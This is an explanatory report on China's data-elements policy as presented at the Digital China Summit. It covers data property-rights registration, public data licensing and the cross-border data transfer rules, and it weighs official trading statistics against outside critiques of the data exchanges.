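# Data governance and the data elements agenda at the Digital China Summit

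## The summit and the idea of data as a factor of production

The Digital China Summit is an annual Chinese government conference on digital policy and technology. It has met in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province, since 2018. Five bodies hosted the ninth edition, on 29 and 30 April 2026:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry
- the National Data Administration (NDA), which the government set up in October 2023 to coordinate data development policy
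- the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, personal data exports and public generative AI services
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Fujian provincial government

The official handbook for that edition, 数字中国建设峰会 (2026), lists the release of policy first among the summit's purposes, ahead of exhibiting products. The organisers planned more than 50 forums and talks, plus an exhibition with 56,000 square metres of core display space. One zone of the exhibition was for "data elements", the usual English rendering of the Chinese term for data as a factor of production, an economic input alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The NDA's whole programme is based on that idea. Most of the evidence about the programme comes from government documents and state media, which are good sources for what the rules are but weaker ones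 for how well they work.

### Data as an economic input

China added data to its official list of factors of production in 2020. The state news agency Xinhua, in *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026), linked the listing to data's growing role in economic growth and digital transformation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, gives a fuller argument in its report on data elements, *数据要素发展报告(2025 年)* (2025).

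CAICT distinguishes three stages at which data creates value. First, data keeps a firm's own systems running. Second, the firm can analyse its stored records to make better decisions. Third, data can move to another organisation and be combined with that organisation's own data. Firms can manage the first two stages on their own, but the third raises questions about rights, prices and security that no single firm can settle, and market policy is meant to address these. CAICT nevertheless warns against treating the third stage as more important than the others, since organisations differ in what they are ready to do.

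Data differs from land and capital in that many firms can use the same dataset at once, each with its own copy. Two farmers cannot plant the same field, and a yuan lent to one firm cannot finance another firm's factory at the same time. The oldest example CAICT gives is a group of London tailors who in 1803 began sharing information about customers who did not pay, a practice that grew into the credit agency Experian. Each tailor learned from the others without losing his own information. The value of data also depends heavily on its use. Records of lorry movements might be worth a good deal to a freight insurer but nothing to a bakery.

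These same properties make data hard to sell. Once a buyer has a copy, nothing physical stops the buyer from passing it on, and a file doesn't show whether the seller had any right to it. Lin Yuchu runs Shenyi Technology, which supplies multilingual text and speech for products such as a translating ring. In People's Daily's *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施 数据流通交易“有证可依”* (2026), Lin said that without authoritative proof of title, buyers worry about where the data came from, and deals become difficult.

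### The Data Twenty Articles and the three rights

In December 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the central policy on this problem, an opinion on basic systems for data. It is nicknamed the "Data Twenty Articles" for its twenty points, which cover property rights, trading, security and the distribution of income. Its best-known idea, three-rights separation, splits the rights in data into three without addressing who owns the data.

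For some years this was more a principle than a rule. As late as October 2025 CAICT complained that nobody had turned the three rights into standards that people could apply directly. Working definitions arrived in July 2026 with the NDA's *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), its trial guidelines for registering data property rights:

- The right to hold data covers keeping lawfully obtained data, or having someone else keep it on the holder's behalf.
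- The right to use data covers processing, combining and analysing it, whether to improve a business or to create new data.
- The right to operate data commercially covers providing it to others, free or for money, by transfer, licence, investment in kind or as security for a loan.

The state broadcaster CCTV gives an example in *数据也有“身份证”了 我国正式推行数据产权登记制度* (2026). A carmaker that lawfully collects data on its production schedules and parts purchases has all three rights. If it lets a bank use the data to assess its credit, the bank gains a right to use it. If it authorises an intermediary to trade the data, the intermediary gains the right to operate it.

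Under the guidelines, the three rights are independent, and several parties can hold the same right in the same data. This suits data, which anyone can copy, but it makes the right much weaker than title to a house, because a registered right of use does not by itself stop others from using the data.

The NDA draws fine distinctions between data rights, as its treatment of web scraping shows. A company that lawfully scrapes public data can register the rights to hold and use it, but can register the commercial right only in products that do not substantially replace those of the business it scraped.

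### Three ways for data to change hands

A data exchange is a trading venue, usually backed by a local government, that lists data products for sale. In outline, a seller turns raw records into a product with a description and terms of use, and gathers evidence that the source is lawful. The exchange reviews the product and lists it. Buyer and seller then negotiate directly, because buyers need such different formats, encryption and delivery. Once they sign a contract, the seller delivers the data or provides access to it. The NDA and the market regulator have published four model contracts for these transactions.

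Companies can trade data without using an exchange. According to CAICT, about four-fifths of trading by value in 2024 took place outside the exchanges, much of it through direct purchases of the kind that credit and business-information firms were making long before exchanges existed. The exchanges are still looking for something that only they can offer, such as compliance services or sections for particular industries.

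Public data, meaning data that government bodies and public service providers collect or produce in their work, can take another route, called authorised operation, in which a government licenses an operator to turn the data into products and services. CAICT described the process that three sets of rules created in 2025. The public body first enters the data in a national register of public data resources. The government draws up a plan and signs an agreement with an operator that sets out which data the operator may use and who is responsible for what. The operator then develops products, such as a service for verifying records, enters them in the register too, and charges for them.

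Because the operator may have no competitor, the rules cap both its fees and its total revenue. Fujian, for example, charges a technical service fee, which rises with the amount of data used, and a fee for storage and computing. It waives the technical service fee for public-interest uses. The legal scholar Deng (2026) argued in *公共数据资源登记的制度缺漏及因应* that registrars of public data check only the form of an application, which does little to control substantive risks, and that lawmakers still need to clarify what an entry in the register proves.

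Trusted data spaces let organisations use one another's data while keeping control of their own. CAICT lists their main parts as identity management, data identifiers, digital contracts and usage controls. These are typically used in that order. Members prove who they are, and a provider describes its data in a catalogue under a standard identifier. The provider and user agree terms, such as the purpose and period of use, in a contract that software can apply. The system then enforces those terms while the user works with the data, and the user may receive a result instead of a copy of the data.

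Trusted data spaces are still being tested. *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), issued by the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT, lists them as one of six technical approaches for pilots between 2024 and 2026. Large-scale construction is to follow in 2027 and 2028, and the main structure is due by 2029.

### The national register

On 16 October 2026, the summit's website announced a "Nationally Unified Data Property Rights Registration System" (Digital China Summit, *Digital News*, 2026). The system had already begun trial operation on 11 September, under the July guidelines.

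Local governments were already running their own registers, with different standards and little recognition of one another's certificates. *面向全国一体化数据市场的登记模式探索* (Wang and Zeng, 2026) found two local models, one that combined data property with intellectual property and one that registered data property alone. Under the combined model, Zhejiang province had issued over 31,000 "data IP" certificates by April 2026 (China IPR, 2026). Older certificates do not convert automatically into the new kind, although registrars may shorten their review where an earlier one covered the same points.

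Registration is voluntary and open to both individuals and organisations. The first registrars are the Beijing International Big Data Exchange, the Shanghai Data Exchange and the Shenzhen Data Exchange, and each can take applications from anywhere in the country. An applicant submits a description and a sample of the data, with evidence of its source and of the rights claimed. The registrar should review these within ten working days, or twenty in complicated cases. It then posts the claim publicly for five working days, deals with objections, stores a record in the national system and issues a certificate valid for up to five years.

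A certificate can serve as proof of rights in a sale. A company can also use it to show lawful control of data when it puts the data on its balance sheet, borrows against it or contributes it as capital. Firms that provide data-trading services must accept the certificate and may not repeat the review, or charge for it again, without good reason. The certificate counts as evidence in a dispute, but a dissatisfied party can still go to court or, if the parties agree, to arbitration. The registrar must follow the outcome.

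So a certificate does not settle ownership, and it does not show that the data is accurate or worth its price, which are assessed separately. It also does not give the holder a new way to sue. China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) made that point about the April draft, and the final text adds no such right. In *产权登记全国统一，充分释放数据要素价值*, an editorial for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, Huang and Chenzou (2026) wrote that the underlying problem is that the guidelines are a policy document, and only legislation can determine how much weight a certificate carries in court.

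A certificate's value will also depend on the registrars. In *推动数据产权制度落地 畅通数据要素流通* (Gao, 2026), the Peking University law professor Chang Peng'ao defended their standard of "reasonable and prudent" review, arguing that combining document checks with fact verification balances quality and speed. People's Daily, which rarely attacks central policy, reported a shortage of qualified reviewers and a lack of detailed standards for scraped and derived data.

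All three registrars also run data markets, which may create a conflict of interest. The NDA's April draft would have barred registrars from supplying data for profit. The final version drops that ban and forbids only "improper" gains from registration work, though a registrar still cannot register its own data with itself.

State media reported only 56 certificates on the first day. CCTV noted that these were then entering a five-day notice period, which comes before a certificate is issued, so the figure is better read as 56 claims that had passed review.

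### One dataset, from scan to sale

To illustrate how the July guidelines would work, suppose a private hospital has 40,000 chest scans from five years of treating patients, and a software company wants them for lung disease research.

1. The hospital takes the scans in the course of its work. Provided it has kept to the law and its contracts, it can register all three rights. A patient who lawfully obtains a copy of a scan can, on the wording of the guidelines, register rights in that copy as well.
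2. The hospital pays a contractor to remove names and mark tumours. The contractor has the files on its computers for months but can register nothing, unless the law or the contract provides otherwise.
3. The hospital applies to the Shenzhen exchange. The reviewer checks, among other things, that the hospital obtained the scans in line with the Personal Information Protection Law. The hospital receives a certificate for all three rights.
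4. The hospital authorises a broker to offer licences, which gives the broker a right to operate the data commercially. The hospital keeps its own rights, so there is no transfer to register. That procedure applies only when a seller retains nothing of the rights it passes on.
5. The software company buys a licence from the broker and gains a right of use. If it takes delivery of the files, the contract should also give it a right to hold them. If it works inside a trusted data space, it may need the right of use alone. In neither case can it resell the scans.
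6. The company measures the tumours and compiles a table of growth rates. If the contract does not assign the table to someone else, and the table differs in substance from the scans and is worth markedly more, the company can register all three rights in it. The hospital's rights in the scans stay as they were.

The rules are less clear for a public hospital, because the guidelines do not mention hospitals. Raw data that government organs collect in their duties cannot enter the property register, while utilities such as water and power companies can generally register theirs. A public hospital's scans might follow the path above, or they might go through authorised operation, in which case the operator could register the finished product after entering it in the public data register.

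### Who promotes and who polices

The NDA's main job is to get data used. Qiu (2026) reported in *国家数据局明确八方面重点任务* that the agency's priorities for 2026 include the property register, pricing for public data, computing networks and datasets for AI. The agency also leads the "Data Elements ×" action plan, a 2024–2026 campaign to spread the use of data across 12 sectors.

The CAC is concerned with the security and content of the same data. In June 2026, for instance, it joined five financial and statistical agencies in issuing a guide to grading financial information by sensitivity. In *从原则到细则*, the lawyers Duan, Quan and colleagues (2026) highlighted the guide's numerical thresholds for when a collection of personal information may become "important data", a legal category with stricter protection. A company selling a dataset therefore has to consider both agencies' rules. A certificate from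 the NDA's system helps show that the company may sell the data, but it does not replace any clearance that the CAC requires before personal data leaves the country.

The duties of the NDA and the CAC overlap somewhat. The NDA's priorities include identifying and protecting important data, and its registrars have to check compliance with privacy law. The 2026 summit programme mostly followed the expected split. The NDA ran the sessions on trusted data spaces, data infrastructure and AI datasets, while the CAC ran one on digital government and another, with the industry ministry, on the governance of AI agents. For the session on cross-border data, where the two agencies' duties overlap most directly, the programme instead listed the China Computer Federation (a professional society) and a data company from Hengqin, next to Macau, as hosts.

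## What the summits announced on data markets, public data and cross-border flows

The National Data Administration (NDA) attended its first Digital China Summit in May 2024, seven months after it was set up. It already had a programme to present, the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), usually called the "Data Elements ×" plan, which had come out that January. Seventeen bodies issued it, including the CAC, the central bank, the health commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The NDA needed the others because it holds little of the data itself. Medical and weather records, for example, are held by hospitals and weather stations, which answer to other agencies.

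The plan covers 12 sectors: manufacturing, agriculture, commerce, transport, finance, science and technology, culture and tourism, healthcare, emergency management, meteorology, urban governance and green development. Many of its proposals reuse records that were made for another purpose. Inspectors could use electricity data to spot closed mines that have secretly restarted work. Insurers could use weather records to design policies, and accident records could inform the sale of used cars.

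By the end of 2026, the 17 bodies wanted more than 300 model applications, average growth of over 20% a year in the data industry, and a doubling of data trading. The trading target is hard to check because the plan gives no starting figure. The applications target is easier to check. *“数据要素×”三年行动计划成效显著* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reported that the NDA had published guides to 760 applications by June 2026. However, the guides describe uses of data and do not show how many organisations have adopted those uses.

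The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the plan, summarises it as advocating large AI models for particular sectors, but the text covers such models unevenly. It calls for scientific text collections and datasets on which to train large models, and it encourages companies to develop "cultural large models". It also asks research institutes and leading firms in fields such as science, culture and transport to pool data, and calls for high-quality training datasets for large models. For most other sectors, the plan proposes forecasting, monitoring and data sharing instead.

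To carry this out, the plan relies on pilots, funding and competitions. The 2026 "Data Elements ×" competition drew more than 145,000 people in over 29,000 teams, according to Gao (2026), in *超14.5万人参加2026年“数据要素×”大赛*. The summit appears only once in the plan, under "propaganda and promotion", as a place to publicise good examples.

The current "Data Elements ×" plan runs until the end of 2026. On 10 November the Digital China Summit website carried a headline saying that China would launch a new three-year round. The headline did not mention any sectors or targets.

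### The summits of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The main data announcement in 2024 was the national survey of data resources for 2023. Jiang Yan, who heads a state research centre on industrial information security, presented the results (Fujian Daily, 2024). China had kept only 2.9% of the data it produced in 2023, and about 40% of the data in storage had gone unused for a year. Data exchanges had found buyers for 17.9% of their products, and only 8.3% of the large companies in the sample had gained extra value by reusing data. The survey described the management and use of data as still at an early stage.

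Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing opened the 2025 summit by calling for better systems for data property rights, income distribution and security, and for more registration and authorised operation of public data. NDA head Liu Liehong called for a national integrated data market with common trading standards, according to China Daily (2025). In another report from the opening, China Daily quoted Liu promising further market reform of data elements.

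These speeches set a direction but did not create rules that a company could use. A month after the summit, the NDA was still compiling a guideline on how to apply data in different fields, according to China Daily. The trial guidelines on registering property rights came out only in July 2026, nearly 15 months after Zhang's speech.

At the 2026 summit Liu declared a "year of data element value release" and presented the NDA's policies as a toolbox called "531", or "5+3+1". The trade newsletter 数据猿 (2026), in *拆解数字中国峰会*, listed its parts:

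- five areas of work: institutions, infrastructure, applications, markets and industry
- three foundations: technology, skilled people and standards
- one priority: using data to advance AI

Liu said that the NDA had developed this toolbox since its founding, and much of its content is older than the name. The applications come from the 2024 plan, and the government had published guides to data standards and data infrastructure by early 2025. So "5+3+1" is better understood as a way of organising existing policies than as a decision made in Fuzhou. The NDA has kept using it. At a conference in Beijing in July, Liu credited the system with speeding up the use of data and promised further measures for particular industries, according to Yicai's *刘烈宏：行业数据价值释放进入纵深推进新阶段* (2026).

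Companies also timed launches for the summit. China Mobile announced that the Chengdu hub of a trusted data space for centrally owned state firms was fully in operation. According to 数据猿, 23 of these firms had joined, and the hub supported 14 applications in areas such as supply chains, logistics and mineral exploration. The launch is evidence that a system was running, but China Mobile's membership figures don't measure how much data the firms exchange. The NDA held a forum on trusted data spaces on 29 April, and two days later Yicai reported that a first group of pilots was moving from trials towards wider use.

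The NDA also called a two-hour meeting on 28 April about the "healthy development" of data groups, the state-owned companies that many local governments have set up to develop and sell data. The 数字中国建设峰会 handbook listed speeches and an exchange of experience, but no release of results. The NDA had already told 12 larger, centrally owned companies to list the data services they would open to others, as part of a campaign described by Huanqiu (2025). The campaign aims to help more than 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2027. In November 2026 the NDA gave the new China National Data Group an important role in it.

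Before the 2026 summit opened, Liu promised more than 30 "policies, reports and standards", according to Xinhua's *9th Digital China Summit to spotlight achievements, tech advancements, ecosystem development* (2026). That total combines binding documents with descriptive ones, so it doesn't show how much policy the summit produced. The handbook gives a format for each forum. Many planned to "release results", which could mean a product, a report or a standard, but only the China Meteorological Administration's forum listed a release of policy. The handbook left the agenda for the opening ceremony blank, so officials may have issued some policies there.

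### Public data

In October 2024, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published an opinion on developing and using public data. The National Development and Reform Commission and the NDA followed in January 2025 with the three sets of rules that now govern registration, licensing and pricing. When Zhang called for more registration and authorised operation in April 2025, he was promoting a system already set out in these rules.

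The 2025 rules create the national register, cap what operators can earn, and normally limit an operator's agreement with the government to five years. They also make products free for public administration and public-interest uses.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details. The national guide to data standards, *国家数据标准体系建设指南* (2024), set a goal of more than 30 new or revised standards by the end of 2026, in areas including authorised operation, the confirmation of data rights and the pricing of data resources.

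Xiamen, Fujian's main southern port, is one of 13 cities piloting a citywide trusted data space. During the 2026 summit, its data bureau said that the space held more than 74.7 billion records and had connected 419 organisations, which had produced 132 applications and over 1,300 data products. The figures, as 数据猿 reported them, do not separate public data from company data or show how many of the products have been bought. The second omission matters more because the 2024 survey found buyers for fewer than one in five exchange products.

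How to share the income from public data remains undecided. A city department that supplies data has to clean it and answer for mistakes, while the operator collects the fees. If the department receives none of that income, it has little reason to supply more than it must. Yicai's *国家数据局：深入实施国有企业数据效能提升行动* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Luan Jie, the NDA's policy director, said the agency planned to explore a way to share the income from authorised operation and to draft rules on who is responsible for developing public data.

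Three weeks later the NDA included both aims in its action plan for the digital economy in the 2026–2030 planning period. Yicai's *国家数据局组织实施数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026) adds that the agency wants to advance a law to promote the digital economy. Such a law could eventually give some data policies a firmer legal basis, depending on what it covers.

### Cross-border data at the 2026 summit

The summit's session on cross-border data took up the afternoon of 30 April, and its theme was compliance, convenience, security and order. The summit handbook names China Electronics' data subsidiary and a Shenzhen research institute of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications among the organisers. For this session it lists only speeches, with no signing ceremony or release of results. Neither the CAC nor the NDA hosted the session, so it was unlikely to change the rules on data exports.

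The National Data Administration (NDA) hosted a forum with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) on 28 April. About 100 people attended, including diplomats from Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, and data officials from four Chinese provinces. The NDA's *Sub-Forum on China-ASEAN Digital Transformation Cooperation Concludes* (2026) describes discussions of ASEAN's digital transformation, greener infrastructure and the use of data elements, but mentions no agreement. One of the opening speakers, Song Xianrong, was leading preparations for a new NDA department for international data governance, so the agency evidently expects to do more work in this area.

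A third item, an "alliance of cities for cross-border data", is less certain. 数据猿 reported that it started up during the summit, at the same time as a Fujian–Hong Kong technology park opened, but named no member cities or founding document. The official handbook does not mention the alliance in its entries for the cross-border session or the Fujian–Hong Kong forum, nor does the NDA's account of the ASEAN forum. Until an official body publishes its membership and terms, the alliance should count only as a reported launch.

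The more concrete step came after the summit. On 2 July, China Daily's *Xiamen to lead national data cooperation pilot projects* (2026) named Xiamen and Quanzhou among the first pilot cities for international cooperation on data. By August the list included Fuzhou as well. The Fujian Provincial Development and Reform Commission's *Fuzhou, Xiamen, and Quanzhou Named Among First Batch of Pilot Cities* (2026) gives each city a different job:

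- Fuzhou is to work with countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia. Its tasks include aligning data rules for a pair of industrial parks that China and Indonesia run together.
- Xiamen is to use China's membership of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to seek common standards with countries such as Brazil. It will concentrate on transport, healthcare and ports.
- Quanzhou, a centre for clothing and footwear, is to make data formats, compliance certificates and trade documents easier for small manufacturers to use abroad.

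Guangzhou began a pilot like Fujian's in September. The Fujian notice attributes the selection to the NDA's support and mentions the summit only as a platform that the province can use later. It does not exempt the cities from the CAC's export rules, so a Quanzhou shoemaker that wants to send customer records abroad still has to comply with those rules first.

### The rules for sending data abroad

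The CAC's provisions on cross-border data flows took effect on 22 March 2024, two months before that year's summit. They relaxed an earlier system under which many more companies had to seek approval. A company must now determine whether an exemption covers its transfer and, if not, which of three procedures applies.

Business data that contains neither personal information nor "important data" can leave freely when it comes from activities such as international trade, academic cooperation or cross-border manufacturing. So can personal information that a company collected abroad and processed in China, provided that it added no personal information or important data from within China. Companies can also send personal information when they need to do so for one of three purposes:

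- to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking or an overseas purchase
- to manage staff across borders under lawful employment rules or a collective contract
- to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency

For other transfers, the procedure depends mainly on how many people's information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of that year. The thresholds are much lower for sensitive information, such as medical or biometric records.

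| What the company sends | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |
| Ordinary personal information on at least 100,000 but fewer than 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
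| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as major power or telecoms networks, face a stricter rule. They need a security assessment to export any personal information, unless an exemption applies.

The standard contract is the least demanding of the procedures. The company signs the CAC's model terms with the recipient abroad, assesses the risks to the people whose data is transferred, and files the contract and the assessment with the provincial branch of the CAC. For certification, an accredited body examines how the company and the recipient handle personal information. This can suit a multinational group that regularly moves data between its own offices. Detailed rules for certification took effect in January 2026. In a security assessment, the CAC itself decides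 whether the transfer may go ahead, and its approval lasts three years.

Free-trade zones can narrow these requirements further. A zone may publish a "negative list" of data that still needs one of the three procedures, and companies in the zone can export any other data without these procedures. The provincial cyberspace authorities approve each list, and the zone files it with the CAC and the NDA. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reported that Zhejiang had issued a list for its zone and that the CAC had answered companies' questions about how the lists work and how to export important data.

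Suppose a Quanzhou shoe company keeps its customer database in Singapore. It does not run critical infrastructure, and none of its records count as important data.

1. It sends payroll records for 600 employees to its Singapore office. If its employment rules are lawful and the office needs the records to manage staff, the transfer is exempt.
2. Between January and June it sends the names, phone numbers and purchases of 80,000 Chinese customers for marketing analysis. This is below 100,000, so it needs none of the three procedures. It must still tell customers, obtain separate consent where the law requires it and assess the privacy risks.
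3. By September the total will reach 240,000 customers. Before it passes 100,000, the company has to put a standard contract in place or obtain certification.
4. It then wants to add medical notes on foot problems for 3,000 customers. These are sensitive, so they would need a contract or certification even if the company had sent nothing else. At 10,000 customers it would need a security assessment.
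5. If the company were in a free-trade zone whose negative list did not cover its marketing data, it could send the 240,000 customer records without a contract or certification. The medical notes would need a separate check against the list.

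## What official figures and outside studies show about the results

Chinese officials usually cite three figures as results of the data programme. Data trading exceeded 160 billion yuan in 2024, the value of trade in company data products and services rose by 39.8% in 2025, and the NDA had published 760 model scenarios by June 2026, against a target of 300. All three come from the NDA, which also runs the programme.

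### The official counts

The National Data Administration (NDA) estimates that transactions in China's data market exceeded 160 billion yuan in 2024. Tang Shining's Xinhua report, *2024年全国数据市场交易规模超1600亿元* (2025), gives this estimate along with growth of more than 30% over 2023 and a doubling of trade on exchanges, but does not explain what the NDA counted. CAICT repeats the NDA's estimate and does not provide a separate measurement. The NDA's rules for its annual survey define turnover on an exchange and a company's income from data products, which includes fees for verifying information as well as sales of datasets. The rules have no item for the market as a whole, so it is unclear whether the total includes, for example, a bank's subscription to a credit database.

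More than 30 billion yuan of the total, or about a fifth, went through exchanges. If that was double the 2023 amount, and the whole market grew by 30%, the exchanges' share rose from roughly 12% to 19% in one year. But the 30 billion includes deals that the parties only filed with an exchange, so some of the growth could come from filing sales that would have happened anyway.

The 39.8% growth figure does not come with an amount in yuan. Luan Jie of the NDA announced it in June 2026, along with a 29.29% rise in the number of company data products and services, Xinhua reported. Without an amount, the size of the increase is unclear, since the same rate would add about 0.4 billion yuan to a market of 1 billion and about 40 billion to a market of 100 billion. If the two rates cover the same products, the average product brought in about 8% more than the year before.

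The "Data Elements ×" plan's target of doubling data trade has no starting figure either, and progress can only be guessed at because the 2024 growth rate covers the whole market while the 2025 rate covers only company data products. If the starting year is 2023 and both rates describe the same market, trade would have risen by about 82% in two years, and another 10% in 2026 would meet the target.

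The 760 scenario guides cover 11 industries rather than the plan's 12. The NDA has also published 417 "typical cases", up from 48 in July 2025. An agency can raise counts like these by publishing more. CAICT says earlier digitisation drives, in which planners chose the applications, left "zombie applications" that nobody used. It hopes that competitions and more open-ended projects will prevent this from happening again.

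At the same press conference, the Chinese Academy of Sciences said researchers in one of its main funding programmes had deposited over 24 petabytes (24 million gigabytes) of data, 93% of which was open to others, according to Science and Technology Daily. This figure is more informative than the scenario count because it gives the open data as a share of a total, but it still doesn't show how many people used the data.

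### Produced, stored and active data

China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, according to *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026). A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Luan put the amount of "active" data at 1.67 zettabytes, or 3.2% of the total, which does not by itself mean that China wastes the rest.

The definitions in the survey report for 2024, 全国数据资源统计调查工作组's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, don't support that conclusion. Production covers all data that people and machines create, copy, capture or consume during the year. Active data is data that someone used at least once in the year, and the working group reports it as a share of the data in storage. A traffic camera that overwrites its footage every week adds 52 weeks of video to production over a year, but never has more than one week of it in storage.

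CCTV reported that China produced nearly 30 times as much data in 2025 as all its computing centres could store, so most of it could not be kept. Machines account for much of the growth. NDA head Liu Liehong said at the 2026 summit that software and AI systems had generated 26.92 zettabytes, more than half of the total, according to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026).

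The proper comparison is between active and stored data:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced during the year (zettabytes) | 41.06 | 52.26 |
| In storage (zettabytes) | 2.09 | 2.53 |
| Active (zettabytes) | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| Active as a share of storage | 62% | 66% |

Companies and public bodies used about two-thirds of the data they stored, and the share is rising. But data counts as active if someone opens it just once in a year, so a company's own payroll records can count in the same way as data bought from a supplier. The active share is therefore a very poor measure of the data market.

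In the 2024 survey, about 66% of companies that lead their industries had bought data, as had 30% of data technology companies. The working group also reported only a "small" rise in the number of companies earning direct income from data, and gave no figure.

The survey had about 14,400 valid responses, including 14,079 from companies and 40 from data exchanges. The working group says it used a stratified sample, dividing companies by size and industry, sampling at random within each group, and scaling the results up to the whole country. The NDA's rules describe a different method, which combines full coverage with a survey of "key" units and has provincial data departments determine which data companies fall within its scope. The rules include companies outside the information technology sector only if they earn at least 100 million yuan a year and run their own data centre, computing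 centre or private cloud. Weighting by size can correct for having too many large companies in the sample, but it provides no information about companies without such facilities.

Companies fill in the survey forms themselves. Officials check that the numbers are consistent and ask about large changes, and Chinese law forbids false returns, but the rules do not require an outside audit. This makes the survey better evidence of trends among large, well-equipped companies than of exact national totals.

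### Outside evidence

In *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, compiled turnover figures for 16 exchanges. In 2023 Shenzhen reported 5 billion yuan, Guiyang and Beijing 2 billion each, and Shanghai 1.1 billion. These four total about 10 billion, which is reasonably consistent with the roughly 15 billion that the NDA's figures imply for all exchanges that year.

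The staff had little confidence in the details. They could not open the websites of many exchanges, possibly because China blocks foreign visitors, and the exchanges they could reach did not publish detailed turnover, so the figures came from research institutes, trade publications and the media. Some figures conflicted, and it was often unclear whether a total covered one year or several, or whether it included deals that an exchange had only registered.

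USCC lists a cumulative 4.5 billion yuan in transactions for the Beijing International Data Exchange up to June 2024. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025) gives nearly 10 billion by the end of 2024. Either the exchange did more business in six months than in its first three years, or the two totals count different things. USCC's staff could only compare published totals. An auditor could find out which is true by matching a sample of deals to contracts and payments and checking whether the buyer and seller belonged to the same group.

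Turnover figures, even if accurate, would not show whether data exchanges make companies more productive. Six provinces, including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, produce 57% of China's data, and the survey's working group found that data resources closely follow economic development. Comparing places with and without a busy exchange would therefore mostly reflect differences in economic development. A convincing study would have to follow similar cities before and after an exchange opened.

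The best-known counts of open public data come from a laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai. It found 370,320 usable datasets on local government platforms in July 2024, according to CAICT, and USCC cites the laboratory's 2025 count of 478,205. The official survey also takes its growth figures for open data from Fudan, so the two sources are not independent. USCC notes that the US government's main site has about 364,000 datasets, but datasets have no standard size, so one office might publish ten years of bus timetables as a single file and another as 120. Quality is a bigger concern, as USCC reports that 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023.

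Evidence on licensed operators comes mainly from individual cases. Jiangsu's provincial data group runs a secure workspace where companies can study descriptions and anonymised samples of public data and build products from them. The provincial exchange then checks and lists the finished products. The Beijing News's *地方数据国企如何走出“省界”？* (2026) reported that 20 public bodies had connected to the workspace and about 80 companies had joined it, developing 242 products. This is good evidence that companies will work under such controls, but judging whether the model is profitable would also require data on sales, costs and repeat customers.

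In June 2025, Fujian's operator delivered the province's first public data products under government-guided prices, under a contract worth more than 1 million yuan, according to CAICT. The sale shows that at least one buyer will pay for such products. The contract is tiny compared with the 10 billion yuan of registered capital that Yicai reports for Fujian's data group, though the group has other business and this was only a first delivery.

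USCC also reports that public traffic data in Wuhan helped companies plan medicine deliveries and manage warehouses. Cases like this show how data can be useful, but governments choose which ones to publicise and rarely include failures.

### The case against the exchanges

Doubters argue first that data is hard to price. USCC finds that the usual valuation methods work poorly because datasets are too varied to price from recent sales, as wheat can be, and their future income is hard to forecast. Chinese accounting rules instead value data initially at what it cost to produce, so an expensive dataset can look valuable on a balance sheet even if nobody wants it.

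Li Jin, chief researcher at the China Enterprise Research Institute, supports the reforms but sees similar problems. In an interview with Yicai, Li said earlier efforts had been piecemeal and it remained difficult to establish rights, set prices, trade and divide the income.

Finance provides the clearest evidence of the pricing problem. By May 2026 companies had issued about 20 billion yuan of securities nominally backed by data, but USCC found that most relied on other income for repayment. The first issue to rely on data alone raised 532 million yuan that month, but a state-owned finance company guaranteed it. In June regulators stopped approving new issues because they were worried about weak underwriting and about local governments' financing companies using the securities to get around debt limits. Investors had mostly been lending against guarantees, so the boom did little to establish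 what data is worth.

If every dataset needs its own negotiation, buyers have little reason to go through an exchange. Four-fifths of trade takes place elsewhere, which suggests that most don't. USCC adds that large private technology companies see their data as a competitive advantage and distrust state-run platforms, especially since the regulatory crackdown that began in 2020. CAICT also finds a shortage of demand. Many companies do not know where data could improve their business, and the mature products are mostly credit reports and verification services, where competition is fierce and margins are thin.

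The doubters also suspect that state bodies are largely trading with one another. USCC reports that government agencies and state-owned companies accounted for most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange as of 2023, but that covers only one exchange and doesn't show who bought the data. The official survey doesn't settle the matter either. On the NDA's form, exchanges report which industries they serve and whether buyers and sellers are from the same province, but not whether those buyers and sellers are state-owned. Adding that question would be an easy way to test the suspicion.

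The NDA replies in part that the market is growing. Liu Liehong counted at least 4,000 connected exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants at the end of 2025, with more than 13,000 products between them, according to USCC. That is about three products each, and the count doesn't include sales. The doubling of exchange trade in 2024 is stronger evidence of growth, subject to the doubts about filed deals.

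Officials have also responded to the doubters with reforms. At a conference in December 2025, the National Data Administration (NDA) set out to clarify the roles of exchanges, platform companies and data service providers, according to its *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation* (2026). A policy issued in 2026 calls for strict limits on the number of exchanges and for mergers where appropriate, according to the Beijing News. To help with pricing, five exchanges and two other organisations launched a shared platform for price information at the 2025 summit. These measures amount to conceding a good part of the doubters' case, since exchanges would not need to merge if they all had enough business.

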